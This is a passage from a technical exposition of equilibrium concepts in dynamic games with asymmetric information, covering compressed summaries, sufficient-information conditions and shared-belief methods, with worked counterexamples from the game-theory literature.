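A compressed strategy cannot do this if Alice's summary is X_2. Bob's view then contains only his belief about X_2, which is 1/3 after either signal. Alice's view is also the same after either signal, because it is calculated as if her action were a coin toss, which makes X_2 equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever X_1 was. Bob's strategy therefore has the same inputs after both signals, so he must guess 1 with the same probability.

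There is no other compressed equilibrium in the gap. First suppose that Bob has the same belief after both signals. He then guesses 1 with the same probability b after both, so β = β′ = b. Alice needs a higher b to make X_2 = 1 when X_1 = −1 than when X_1 = 1, so she can't be indifferent in both cases. But equal beliefs require her to make X_2 = 1 equally often in both, so she must do it always or never. If she always does it, Bob would always guess −1, and if she never does, he would always guess 1. Either response would give her a reason to change.

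Now suppose that the beliefs differ. If signal −1 led to the higher belief, Bob would guess 1 at least as often after signal 1. Alice would then make X_2 = 1 for certain when X_1 = 1, since that takes less encouragement, and signal −1 could not lead to the higher belief after all. So signal 1 leads to the higher belief, and at most one of the two beliefs is exactly 1/3. This leaves two possibilities:

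- Bob always guesses 1 after signal −1. Then β is at least 0.8, which for c below 1.4 is enough to make Alice flip whenever X_1 = −1. Bob's belief after signal −1 would then be at least 0.8, and he would guess −1.
- Bob never guesses 1 after signal 1. Then β is four times β′. Alice's choices require β to be at most (1 + c)/3 and β′ to be at least (1 − c)/3, which is possible only if c is at least 0.6.

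Therefore, no compressed equilibrium with X_2 as the summary exists for c strictly between 0 and 0.6. The same argument shows that the equilibrium in the table is the only one in the full game, so the short summary loses the game's only equilibrium. At c = 0 a compressed equilibrium does exist, because Bob can guess 1 with probability 1/3 after either signal.

The remedy is to let Alice remember more. If her summary is the pair (X_1, A), it still meets the three conditions for sufficient private information, and Bob's view becomes:

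| Signal | X_1 = −1, flipped | X_1 = −1, kept | X_1 = 1, kept | X_1 = 1, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4/15 | 8/15 | 1/15 | 2/15 |
| 1 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 |

The first and third columns of probabilities, where X_2 = 1, add up to 1/3 in each row. But the rows are now different, so a compressed strategy can assign them different guesses, and the equilibrium is available again. Alice has no use for the extra memory, since she doesn't act in period 2. It helps only because a longer summary makes Bob's view more detailed.

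The second part of Tavafoghi and colleagues' 2018 work includes a theorem that every zero-sum game has an equilibrium of this kind. The example also conflicts with this theorem, if the theorem is meant to cover every summary that meets their conditions. Their proof uses the fact that a zero-sum game has a unique value. At q = 1/3, Alice's expected payoff in period 2 is indeed 2/3 whatever Bob does, but Bob's guess determines her payoff when X_2 = 1 compared with when X_2 = −1, and she chooses between those two outcomes in period 1.

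### Bayesian Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibria

Unlike Bayesian Nash equilibrium, perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every point of the game. Alice and Bob's equilibria satisfy both definitions because Bob can apply Bayes' rule to either signal.

The backward procedure is a method for finding Bayesian Nash equilibria, but it goes part of the way to perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It solves a stage game for every list of views, including those that only a deviation could produce, so it already excludes many empty threats. One remaining weakness is that a strategy may be optimal only for an unreasonable reset view. The other concerns private evidence.

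For example, suppose a worker can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk for free. An alarm rings with probability 1/2 if the worker shirks and never rings otherwise. The partner can then sue, which costs the worker 10 and the partner 3. The prediction is that the worker works and the partner sues if the alarm rings.

If both the worker and the partner hear the alarm, the procedure rules out this prediction. The alarm resets the partner's belief, but suing lowers the partner's payoff by 3 whatever the partner believes, so suing is not an equilibrium of the stage game. The worker can therefore expect no lawsuit and shirks.

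Now suppose only the partner hears the alarm, so the two observe nothing in common. As we saw earlier, a partner who hears it gets 0/0 for its private belief, so the stage game does not restrict what the partner does after an alarm, and the threat to sue can still be part of an equilibrium. The worker treats its own action as undecided, so it expects shirking to lead to an alarm half the time and cost 1/2 × 10 = 5 on average. It therefore prefers to work at a cost of 1, and the partner never has to sue. The profile is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but it isn't perfect Bayesian, because suing is a mistake whatever the partner believes.

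This is a counterexample to the claim by Ouyang and colleagues, from the previous section, that their method always produces perfect Bayesian equilibria when the agents have no common observations. The two kinds of equilibrium differ in substance here, since in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game the partner never sues and the worker shirks.

Adding a little noise makes the claim true. Suppose the alarm also rings with probability 0.01 when the worker works. A partner who hears it now has a well-defined belief that the worker worked and the alarm was false. Suing would lower the partner's payoff by 3 and bring no benefit, so the partner does not sue in an equilibrium of the stage game, and the worker shirks.

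Tavafoghi and colleagues assume noise of this kind, but they only need every deviation that one agent can detect to be detectable by all agents from the common information. This requirement is met when both hear the alarm, and in games where everyone sees all the actions, but not when only the partner hears the alarm.

Public detection helps because all agents know that the old belief has failed, and they can together replace it with one that allows for whatever each of them might privately know. If only one agent has the evidence, the others see nothing unusual and continue to apply Bayes' rule, which keeps the probability of that agent's evidence at zero.

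An agent can always detect its own deviations, so the requirement only makes sense if it refers to others' deviations. Even then, it isn't enough to make a single shared belief work, because a worker who secretly shirks still gets 0/0 from it. The separate views solve that problem, but they don't solve the case of the partner who privately hears the alarm. They are enough for perfect Bayesian equilibrium if no private observation is ever impossible and any resets are reasonable.

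### Solving for beliefs and strategies together

The backward procedure needs a solution for every list of views, and there are infinitely many lists even in a finite game. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) avoids this by computing only the beliefs that go with one pair of strategies at a time. The paper studies two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Each player has its own noisy measurement of the state and doesn't see the other's measurements or actions.

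Each player keeps an estimate z^i_t of the state and chooses the action

u^i_t = K^i_t z^i_t,

where the matrix K^i_t is the player's strategy. If the matrices are fixed and both players know them, a forward calculation shows how the players should update their estimates. If the updating rules are fixed, a backward calculation gives the best matrices. The two calculations depend on each other, since a player doesn't see the other's actions and can only allow for them by using the other's predicted strategy. Guan and colleagues therefore alternate between them, looking for matrices and updating rules that satisfy both. They also give a version for games that never end, in which the players care about their average cost.

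When we alternated between a prediction and the best response to it for Alice and Bob at c = 1.2, the predictions cycled. The linear game is less prone to cycling because a small change in a player's estimate leads to a small change in its action, whereas Bob's guess jumps at 1/3.

Guan and colleagues get this simplicity by making a strong assumption about beliefs. They assume that each player expects the other's estimate to equal its own, which stops the players from reasoning endlessly about each other's estimates. A player with an accurate sensor would therefore expect a rival with a poor one to have reached the same estimate. They call the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and they defend the assumption with earlier numerical work in which simple beliefs came close to more elaborate ones. They also compare each player's strategy only with other linear strategies of the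 same form, although they acknowledge that linear strategies are not optimal in general. In a compressed equilibrium, by contrast, no player can do better by switching to any other strategy, linear or not.

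## What is lost when agents use compressed information

No agent can improve on a compressed equilibrium by using a longer memory. But a game may also have equilibria in which the agents rely on details that the summaries and views leave out, and compression removes these equilibria. Sometimes it removes every equilibrium, as it did in Alice and Bob's game when c was small.

### A threat that needs a memory

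Tavafoghi and colleagues illustrate the milder loss with a game that two agents play twice. Agent 1 chooses U or D, agent 2 chooses L, M or R, and both see the actions after each period. These are the payoffs in each period, with agent 1's first:

| Agent 2's choice | If agent 1 chooses U | If agent 1 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| L | 8, 3 | 0, 1 |
| M | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| R | 2, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the agents play only once, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, (U, R) and (D, M). It also has one mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which agent 1 chooses U with probability 1/5 and agent 2 chooses M with probability 2/3 and R otherwise.

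Nothing in this game changes over time and nobody has private information, so the views are trivial and a compressed strategy can depend only on the period. Whatever the agents do in period 1, they therefore play the same one-period equilibrium in period 2. Their actions in period 1 have no later consequences, so they must play a one-period equilibrium then too. The two pure equilibria can be combined across the periods in four ways, and including the mixed equilibrium brings the total to nine. Of these nine, agent 1 does best when they play (U, R) in both periods, which gives agent 1 a total of 4 and agent 2 a total of 20.

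Agents who remember period 1 have another equilibrium. They play (U, L) in period 1. If agent 2 chose L, they play (U, R) in period 2, and otherwise they play (D, M). Agent 2 could get 10 instead of 3 in period 1 by choosing R, a gain of 7, but it would then get 2 instead of 10 in period 2, a loss of 8, so it chooses L. Agent 1 has no reason to deviate, because U is its best response to L and its own first action does not affect what follows. The threat is credible because (D, M) is an equilibrium of the one-period game.

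Agent 1 now gets 10 in total and agent 2 gets 13. Agent 2 would have preferred (U, R) twice, and the two payoffs add up to 23 instead of 24. So compression rules out by far the best outcome for agent 1 here, but that outcome isn't one that both agents would prefer.

### Whether such equilibria are worth keeping

Tavafoghi and colleagues accept this loss. They call agent 2's first action payoff-irrelevant because it has no effect on what the agents can earn in period 2. They also doubt that agents in a changing environment would reach elaborate agreements, and add that each agent already has a difficult POMDP to solve.

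They also argue that these schemes are fragile. A small change to the example supports them. Suppose the agents no longer see each other's actions, and learn their payoffs only at the end. After period 1, both see a public report on whether agent 2 chose L, which is wrong with probability ε. Agent 2 then expects

3 + 10(1 − ε) + 2ε = 13 − 8ε from choosing L, and

10 + 2(1 − ε) + 10ε = 12 + 8ε from choosing R.

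The threat works only if ε is at most 1/16. If agent 1 alone sees the report, the threat fails at any nonzero error rate. Agent 1 predicted L, so it concludes that a report of anything else is wrong. It expects agent 2 to play R next, so its best response is U. Agent 1 therefore never punishes, and agent 2 can safely take the 10. The agents can still play (U, R) twice, because this doesn't depend on any report.

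Another argument for compressed equilibria is that they extend Markov perfect equilibrium, which the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed for games in which everybody sees the state and the actions. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies depend only on the current state. Tavafoghi and colleagues say that their concept shares its principle that bygones are bygones. The example shows why this might appeal to the agents. After a deviation, they are supposed to play (D, M), which gives them 1 and 2, although (U, R) would give them 2 and 10. If they could talk between the periods, both would want to ignore the deviation, but agent 2 will deviate if it foresees this.

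Tavafoghi and colleagues also take from Markov perfect equilibrium the principle that minor changes in the past should have minor effects. Compressed equilibria don't always satisfy it, since Bob's guess switches completely when his belief crosses 1/3. Their argument that an agent should not behave fundamentally differently with rivals than with teammates is unconvincing, because teammates who have agreed on a plan don't need threats to keep them to it.

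The main reply comes from the study of repeated games, whose main objective, as Tavafoghi and colleagues describe it, is to find self-enforcing punishments and rewards that improve on playing a one-period equilibrium every time. For example, firms may keep prices high because they fear a price war. Under a theory restricted to payoff-relevant information, firms in an unchanging market would just repeat a one-period equilibrium, so the theory could not explain how the threat of a price war sustains collusion. Tavafoghi and colleagues grant that agreements on punishments are more likely in settings like this, where little changes and the agents know much the same things. Their case for compressed equilibria is therefore strongest for games with a complicated state and a lot of private information.

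### A refuted conjecture

Losing every equilibrium is more serious because the agents then have no compressed prediction to share. In 2017, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis studied games in which all actions are public and each agent privately sees its own part of the state. They conjectured that these games always have an equilibrium based on a common-information belief. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* refutes the conjecture with a counterexample.

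The moves and payoffs are the same as in the previous section's game, but Bob now sees whether Alice kept X_1 or flipped its sign, and he gets no signal about X_1. After an idle period, he guesses X_2.

Tang and colleagues work out all the equilibria of a version without the idle period, for c between 0 and 1/3. There is only one. Alice makes X_2 = 1 with probability 1/3 whatever X_1 is. Bob guesses 1 with probability 1/3 + c if she flipped the state and 1/3 − c if she kept it. For c = 0.2 these probabilities are 8/15 and 2/15, and Alice expects:

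| | Keep | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 = −1 | 0.2 + 13/15 = 16/15 | 2 × 8/15 = 16/15 |
| X_1 = 1 | 0.2 + 2 × 2/15 = 7/15 | 1 − 8/15 = 7/15 |

She is indifferent in both rows, so she is willing to randomise. Bob's belief that X_2 = 1 is 1/3 after either action, which makes him indifferent too.

Tang and colleagues show that there is no other equilibrium by using the fact that the game is zero-sum. Alice must therefore choose a strategy that maximises the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever Bob does. Always keeping the state guarantees c + 1/2, or 0.7 here. The mixture guarantees c/2 + 2/3, or about 0.77, which is more than any other strategy does as long as c is below 1/3. Bob's two probabilities are the only ones that leave Alice willing to play the mixture.

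As in the previous section, a strategy based only on Bob's belief about X_2 cannot produce this equilibrium, because the belief is the same in both cases. Bob can still make a best response with compressed information, but he cannot choose among equally good responses in the way that keeps Alice to her predicted strategy.

The example includes an idle period because the compressed strategies in the paper on games among teams use a few of the latest actions as well as beliefs. If Bob guessed immediately, he could still use Alice's action. After the idle period, her action is too old for a compressed strategy to use. Whether a compressed equilibrium exists can therefore depend on a pause that changes nobody's information or payoffs.

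The failure is narrow, though, because compressed strategies can come as close to equilibrium as we like, but none is exactly an equilibrium. If Alice flips with probability 0.343 instead of 1/3 when X_1 = −1, Bob's beliefs are about 0.340 after a flip and 0.337 after a keep. Because these differ, a belief-based strategy can attach different guesses to them. If Bob uses 8/15 and 2/15, Alice has no reason to change, and Bob could gain only about 0.006 by switching to his best guess. Bob can infer what Alice did from the tiny difference in his beliefs, although using beliefs was supposed to let him forget it. Maskin and Tirole found that equilibria can fail to exist in a similar way in games where each player has a fixed private type, and they proposed studying the limits of such near-equilibria instead.

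### Fixed summaries and summaries that depend on strategies

In *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, an equilibrium always exists if the agents keep the whole common record and compress only their private information. The published version adds that these equilibria give the same set of payoffs as all Nash equilibria. The losses come when agents also turn the common record into beliefs.

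Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the summary depends on the agents' strategies. A strategy-independent summary is a fixed function of what an agent has seen and done, such as its latest observation or the number of periods in which it has worked. A belief is usually strategy-dependent. In the project with a hidden worker, the same record of "no success" gives the partner a belief of 1/3 if it expects the worker to work and 1/2 if it expects the worker to shirk. Subramanian (2024) explains in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Asymmetric Information* that we therefore have to determine the compression and the strategies at the same time.

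Subramanian also outlines how to prove that an equilibrium exists when the summary of private information is fixed:

1. Require every agent to take each available action with at least some small probability ε, so that every record can occur.
2. Hold the other agents' strategies fixed. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem whose state consists of the common record and its own summary.
3. Solve this problem by dynamic programming to find agent i's best responses, and do the same for every agent.
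4. Use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some profile is a best response to itself.
5. Let ε shrink to zero and take the limit.

When summaries are fixed, the same records share a summary throughout this argument. Beliefs depend on the prediction, so two records can lead to different beliefs under one prediction and to the same belief under another. The near-equilibria of Alice and Bob show how step 5 then fails. As Alice's probability approaches 1/3, the two beliefs approach each other, but Bob still responds to them differently. In the limit the beliefs are equal, so a belief-based strategy can no longer distinguish the two records.

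The hidden-action model also naturally fits games among teams. If we treat each team as a single player, it chooses a set of prescriptions, which its rivals cannot see even when they see every action. Subramanian notes that the 2017 results for public actions do not directly apply here, but the later approach with a separate view for each agent does.

### Mutually sufficient information

Tang and colleagues look for fixed summaries with two properties. The first is that an equilibrium in summary-based strategies always exists. The second, which is harder to satisfy, is that these equilibria give every equilibrium payoff that agents with full memories could obtain.

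Let h^i_t be agent i's full record, (c_t, p^i_t), and let k^i_t be a fixed summary of all of it, common and private. The agent must be able to update k^i_t from the previous summary and the latest news. The summaries are mutually sufficient information if the following two equations hold for every agent i, whatever summary-based strategies the others use:

P(k^i_{t+1} | h^i_t, a^i_t) = P(k^i_{t+1} | k^i_t, a^i_t)

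E[u^i_t | h^i_t, a^i_t] = E[u^i_t | k^i_t, a^i_t]

Compressed information is mutually sufficient if each agent's summary predicts that agent's next summary and current utility as well as the full record does. These are the usual requirements for a single-agent problem, applied to each agent in turn while the others also use summaries. Tang and colleagues prove that mutually sufficient information guarantees at least one Bayesian Nash equilibrium and at least one sequential equilibrium in which agents use only their summaries.

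They also give a test that is easier to apply. Summaries are mutually sufficient if k^i_t always gives agent i the same belief about the state and the other agents' summaries as h^i_t does. Ouyang and colleagues' private summaries have this property if every agent also remembers all of C_t. This is why the hidden-action version of the Alice and Bob game has an equilibrium for every c once Bob can respond to the signal itself.

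If everybody sees the state and all actions, the current state alone is mutually sufficient, so a Markov perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game of this kind. In a game without a state, such as the one with payoffs of 8 and 3, any summary of past actions is mutually sufficient if all agents keep the same one and can update it. An empty summary leaves only the nine equilibria we started with. But the agents could instead keep one bit recording whether agent 2 chose L in period 1, which is also mutually sufficient and allows the equilibrium with the threat. An agent with limited memory can therefore still punish if the designer of the summary keeps the right bit.

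### Unilaterally sufficient information

Tang and colleagues use a simple game to show that mutually sufficient summaries can lose payoffs. We can think of the players as a tenant and a neighbour. The tenant chooses whether to hold a loud party, which gives the tenant a payoff of 1 and the neighbour −1. The neighbour hears whether there was a party and then writes the tenant a reference, which is worth 1 to the tenant if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The reference does not affect the neighbour's payoff.

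| Equilibrium | Tenant's payoff | Neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant holds the party, and the neighbour writes a good reference whatever happens | 2 | −1 |
| The tenant stays quiet, and the neighbour writes a good reference only if there was no party | 1 | 0 |

Both references are worth the same to the neighbour, so the neighbour can forget whether there was a party and still choose a reference equally well. An empty summary for the neighbour and a full memory for the tenant are therefore mutually sufficient. But forgetting makes the neighbour worse off. The reference can no longer depend on whether there was a party, so the tenant always holds one and the neighbour always gets −1.

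Unilaterally sufficient information rules this out. A summary k^i_t has this property if, for every strategy profile,

P(x_t, h_t | k^i_t) = F^i(h^i_t | k^i_t) · Φ^i(x_t, h^{-i}_t | k^i_t),

where h_t lists all the agents' records, F^i depends only on agent i's own strategy, and Φ^i depends only on the others' strategies. Given the summary, the details that agent i has dropped must carry no further information about the state or about what the others have seen and done. Their probabilities must also not depend on how the others behave. The neighbour's empty summary fails this last requirement, since the probability of a party depends on the tenant's strategy.

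Every set of unilaterally sufficient summaries is mutually sufficient, so an equilibrium exists. Tang and colleagues also prove that summary-based strategies give the same Bayesian Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs as strategies based on full records.

The proof treats the dropped details as a private coin. Suppose everyone can see how many vans each depot sends out, the two fleets change independently given those numbers, and each dispatcher privately knows how many of its own vans work. One dispatcher with eight working vans sends all eight if it had more than eight yesterday, and otherwise sends four. Suppose also that, given the public record and today's eight, the probability that it had more yesterday is 0.3. The dispatcher can then forget yesterday's number and send eight vans with probability 0.3. In general, if g is the original strategy, the replacement is

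ρ^i(a^i | k^i) = Σ_{h^i} F^i(h^i | k^i) · g^i(a^i | h^i).

The rival sees eight vans with the same probability as before, so it has no reason to change its own strategy. We can then replace the rival's strategy in the same way. This works because the 0.3 doesn't depend on what the rival does. No coin could replace the neighbour's memory of the party in this way, because the tenant would lose the reward for staying quiet.

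Tang and colleagues show that the full public record together with an agent's own current state is unilaterally sufficient in games like this one. The dispatchers can therefore forget old breakdowns without making either of them worse off, but this result doesn't justify forgetting any of the public record.

### Threats that rest on strange beliefs

Unilaterally sufficient summaries do not preserve all the payoffs of weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which places no restriction on beliefs after events that have zero probability in equilibrium. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which agent 2 has a private type, −1 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 privately tosses a fair coin marked −1 and 1. The coin is independent of agent 2's type and does not affect anyone's payoffs.

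In period 1, agent 2 can gain 0.2 by taking an action that makes agent 1 lose 1. Agent 1 sees whether agent 2 takes it. In period 2, each agent picks −1, 0 or 1. Agent 1 earns 1 if it picks 0 or agent 2's type. Agent 2 loses 1 if both agents pick the same number.

Agent 1 can deter agent 2 from taking the money by threatening to pick each number with probability 1/3. Agent 2 would then expect 0.2 − 1/3 = −0.13 from taking the money. If it leaves the money, agent 1 picks 0, and agent 2 can avoid any loss by picking something else. But the threat is hard to justify, because no single belief would make agent 1 willing to pick all three numbers. Agent 1 is sure to earn 1 by picking 0, so it is willing to pick 1 only if certain that agent 2's type is 1, and −1 only if certain that the type is −1.

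The coin avoids this problem. If it shows 1, agent 1 is certain that agent 2's type is 1, and picks 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. If it shows −1, agent 1 is certain that the type is −1, and picks −1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Averaged over the coin, agent 1 picks each number with probability 1/3. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits these beliefs because agent 2 never takes the money in equilibrium.

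Agent 1's summary is unilaterally sufficient even if it omits the coin. But if agent 1 has forgotten the coin, it has only one belief after agent 2 takes the money, so it uses at most two of the numbers. Agent 2 can then pick the third number and keep its 0.2, which reduces agent 1's total payoff from 1 to at most 0.

This loss seems minor, because the threat depended on agent 1 treating an unrelated coin as evidence about agent 2's type. Sequential equilibrium rules out the threat because it requires agent 1 to hold the same belief whichever side comes up. Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows it, even without the coin, because agent 1 doesn't have to be willing to carry out the threat.

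Tang and colleagues report that Watson's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits the same strange beliefs. But Battigalli's version is stricter and coincides with sequential equilibrium in two-player games. Tang and colleagues conjecture that unilaterally sufficient summaries also preserve all the payoffs of Battigalli's version in games with three or more players.

### The open question about beliefs

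Tang and colleagues proved their theorems only for strategy-independent summaries. In 2024, they left open whether any strategy-dependent summary can guarantee that an equilibrium exists, or preserve all the equilibria that agents with full memories would have. The game between Alice and Bob shows that combining private summaries with common-information beliefs does neither.

An answer would matter for computation because a fixed summary that includes the whole public record grows every period. The backward procedure of the previous section would then have to solve a stage game for every possible record.

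A longer private summary for Alice would restore the equilibrium in this example, as it did when her action was hidden. If she remembers X_1 as well as X_2, Bob's view includes a belief about X_1. In equilibrium, the probability that X_1 = −1 is 1/3 after a flip and 2/3 after a keep, so Bob can respond to the two actions differently. But we chose to add X_1 because we already knew the equilibrium and could see which distinction Bob needed. Tang and colleagues want a rule that works without that knowledge.

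## Games in which one shared belief is enough

Players need separate beliefs only if a secret deviation can make a shared belief wrong in a way that matters. In some games, the shared belief doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, so a deviation can't affect it. In others, a deviation distorts only the part of the belief that describes what the deviator already knows. In zero-sum games, a single shared belief is enough to calculate the payoff each side can expect, but not always how each side should play.

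### When strategies do not affect the belief

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, argue that backward induction fails in games with asymmetric information because beliefs depend on past strategies. They study the games where this dependence is absent. Their condition is that, for any two strategy profiles g and h that can both produce the common record c_t,

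P(x_t, p_t | c_t) under g = P(x_t, p_t | c_t) under h.

The team's update rule then no longer depends on the prescriptions and becomes π_{t+1} = η_t(π_t, z_{t+1}). Everyone computes the same correct new belief, whether an agent announces a deviation or keeps it secret.

One-step delayed sharing meets this condition. All observations and actions become public after one period, so only each agent's latest observation is private. For example, suppose a bridge is in good or bad repair with equal probability and stays that way. Depot 1's drivers report on it, and they are right with probability 0.8. Today they report that it is bad, and the depot sends no vans across. Depot 2's belief tomorrow that the bridge is bad depends on what has become public:

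| Depot 1's rule | Only the action is public | The action and the report are public |
|---|---|---|
| Cross only after a good report | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Never cross | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If depot 2 sees only depot 1's action, it needs to know depot 1's rule to interpret that action. Once the report is public, the rule no longer matters. In general, under a one-step delay, the agents chose all their past actions using records that are now public. The probabilities of those choices are therefore the same for every possible state, and they cancel in Bayes' rule. With a longer delay, an action can become public while the observation behind it is still private, and Nayyar and colleagues note that their condition then fails.

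They also give an example in which agent 2's own observations become public after a delay of any length d. Only agent 1 can influence the state, and agent 2 sees everything agent 1 sees and does. Agent 1 has no private information, so its actions reveal nothing, and agent 2's actions have no effects for anyone to interpret.

In another of their examples, everyone sees a global state, and each agent has a local state that only it sees. All actions are public. The next local states depend on the current global state and the actions, but not on the current local states. An agent's action may reveal its local state, but this information is out of date by the next period.

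More generally, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) say in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* that signalling requires private information that still affects somebody's payoff after the current period. Otherwise, the other agents have no reason to infer it from an action. They could still use it to coordinate rewards and punishments, but Ouyang and colleagues don't count this as signalling.

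Hidden actions are compatible with strategy-independent beliefs if they affect nothing that anyone observes. Tavafoghi and colleagues give the example of agents who receive noisy readings of a state that nobody can influence. Two traders who secretly bet on the weather would fit. A trader who departs from the predicted bet still interprets tomorrow's weather the same way, whereas a worker who secretly shirks interprets a lack of success differently than if they had worked.

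Tavafoghi and colleagues also list games in which one player sees the state, only the other player can influence it, and both see all actions. These games don't generally meet the condition. In the bit-guessing example, neither agent can change the bit, but the belief after A = 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on agent 1's prescription.

When beliefs are independent of strategies, the backward procedure no longer needs a fixed point between the strategies and the update rule. Everyone knows the update rule before anyone proposes a strategy, so each period is an ordinary finite game and always has a solution. The 0/0 problem also disappears, because the shared belief gives positive probability to any private information an agent could have under some strategy consistent with the common record.

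*Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) applies the same idea to games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In these games, the backward calculation needs only the mean of the shared belief. Under the paper's assumptions, exactly one equilibrium of this type exists, although the game may have other Nash equilibria.

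### When actions are public and private states are independent

One shared belief can also be enough when signalling does occur. In the model that Ouyang and colleagues studied in 2015, each agent n privately sees its own state X^n. Everyone sees all the actions and a noisy public signal Y^n about each agent's state. The states start out independent, and once the actions are known, each evolves independently of the others. The shared belief is then a product with one factor per agent:

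π_t(x^1, ..., x^N) = π^1_t(x^1) × ... × π^N_t(x^N)

To see why the belief keeps this form, suppose everyone has just seen the actions a and the signals y. Before rescaling, the probability of the old states x and new states x′ is

Π_n π^n_t(x^n) · σ^n_t(a^n | x^n, π_t) · P(y^n | x^n, a) · P(x′^n | x^n, a).

Since a and y are known, the terms for agent n involve no other agent's state. We can therefore sum over the old states and rescale for each agent separately:

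π^n_{t+1}(x′) = Σ_x π^n_t(x) σ^n_t(a^n | x, π_t) P(y^n | x, a) P(x′ | x, a) / Σ_x π^n_t(x) σ^n_t(a^n | x, π_t) P(y^n | x, a)

Agent i's predicted rule, σ^i, is used only to update agent i's own factor. If agent i secretly follows a different rule, that factor may be wrong, but it describes X^i, which agent i can see. Agent i forms a belief about the others by multiplying their factors. Ouyang and colleagues prove that these factors are correct whatever agent i does, as long as the others follow their predicted rules.

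For example, suppose each depot has a large or a small fleet with equal probability. Depot 1 is expected to send eight vans if its fleet is large and four if it is small. Depot 2 is expected to toss a coin between eight and four if its fleet is large, and to send four if it is small. Depot 1 has a large fleet but sends four vans anyway, and depot 2 also sends four. The shared belief is then:

| | Depot 2's fleet is large | Depot 2's fleet is small |
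|---|---|---|
| Depot 1's fleet is large | 0 | 0 |
| Depot 1's fleet is small | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If depot 1 conditions this table on its own large fleet, it gets 0/0. But it can use depot 2's factor, (1/3, 2/3), directly. It needs its own factor, (0, 1), only to predict how depot 2 will act, since depot 2 is now certain that depot 1's fleet is small. Everyone can see that depot 1 sent four vans, but only depot 1 knows that it would have sent four with either fleet.

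The separate views that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2023 also factorise in these games. Agent i's view differs from the shared belief only in agent i's own factor. In depot 1's view, its own factor is (1/2, 1/2), because a coin toss between four and eight vans reveals nothing about its fleet.

The 2015 paper calls this kind of factor a signalling-free belief. It is calculated by taking the observed actions as given, regardless of why an agent chose them. Two short lists per agent, one predicted and one signalling-free, are enough to construct all the views in these games. With five agents and ten possible states each, a full joint table has 100,000 entries, whereas these lists contain 100 numbers in total.

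With factorisation, a reset also discards less information. If an agent takes an action that the prediction rules out, only that agent's factor has to be reset, so the agents keep what they have learned about everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues require the new factor to give probability zero to any state that the signalling-free belief excludes, and the simplest choice is the signalling-free belief itself. All agents see the surprising action, so they reset the factor together. If the backward procedure has a solution, it therefore gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. But a solution may not exist for this class of games, as the refutation of the conjecture in the previous section showed.

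### How hidden actions link the private states

Now suppose the depots can't see how many vans the other sent. Each is expected to send eight if its fleet is large and four if it is small. The map shows a jam if at least twelve vans cross the bridge, so a jam means that at least one fleet is large:

| After a jam | Depot 2's fleet is large | Depot 2's fleet is small |
|---|---|---|
| Depot 1's fleet is large | 1/3 | 1/3 |
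| Depot 1's fleet is small | 1/3 | 0 |

This table isn't a product of two factors. Each fleet is large with probability 2/3, so a product would give probability 4/9 to both being large, but the table gives 1/3. A depot with a large fleet assigns probability 1/2 to the rival's fleet being large, while a depot with a small fleet is certain that the rival's is large. As we saw earlier, what a jam reveals about one depot depends on how many vans the other sent.

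A deviator's error now affects its belief about its rival. Suppose depot 1 has a large fleet but secretly sends only four vans, and the map shows a jam. The rival must have sent eight, so its fleet is certainly large. But if depot 1 conditions the table on its own large fleet, it gets a probability of only 1/2 that the rival's is large. The table has no entry for "large fleet, sent four", and if we add one, its predicted probability is zero. Under depot 1's own beliefs, this case has positive probability, and conditioning on it gives the correct answer of 1.

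Li, Qi and Ding (2026), in *Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information*, study a related problem in a linear system. Two controllers with different objectives receive measurements one period late. Controller 2 also learns everything that controller 1 has measured and done, while controller 1 learns nothing from controller 2. The common information is therefore what controller 1 knows. Controller 2's estimate of the state is the common estimate plus a private correction whose mean is zero given the common information.

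Controller 1 can't see what controller 2 does, so it has to estimate the state using the rule it expects controller 2 to follow. Li and colleagues find an explicit equilibrium in which all strategies are linear functions of these estimates. They also prove that giving a controller richer information lowers its cost. But, like Guan and colleagues, they look for an equilibrium only among linear strategies.

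### The single belief of 2018

In the second part of their 2018 work, Tavafoghi and colleagues use one shared belief for general games with hidden actions. Their full-support assumptions make every state, and every sequence of private observations, possible after any sequence of actions. The 2023 construction differs in several ways:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs based on common information | One for everybody | One for each agent |
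| Agent i's own past actions | Follow the prediction | Left open |
| Private observations | Always possible, whatever the agents did | May be impossible after some actions |
| Reset after an impossible common observation | Must allow for all private summaries that could have arisen | Any fixed distribution |
| Equilibrium | Perfect Bayesian | Bayesian Nash |

The 2018 belief is correct for a deviator as long as the prediction gives the deviator's private summary positive probability. In that case, some record that fits the prediction leads to the same summary, and records with the same sufficient summary lead to the same belief about the state and the other agents. This condition holds, for example, if the summary is a noisy reading that could have any value whatever the agent did.

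But the full-support assumptions concern states and observations, not actions, so a worker who secretly shirks still gets 0/0 from the shared belief.

### What one belief can tell us about a zero-sum game

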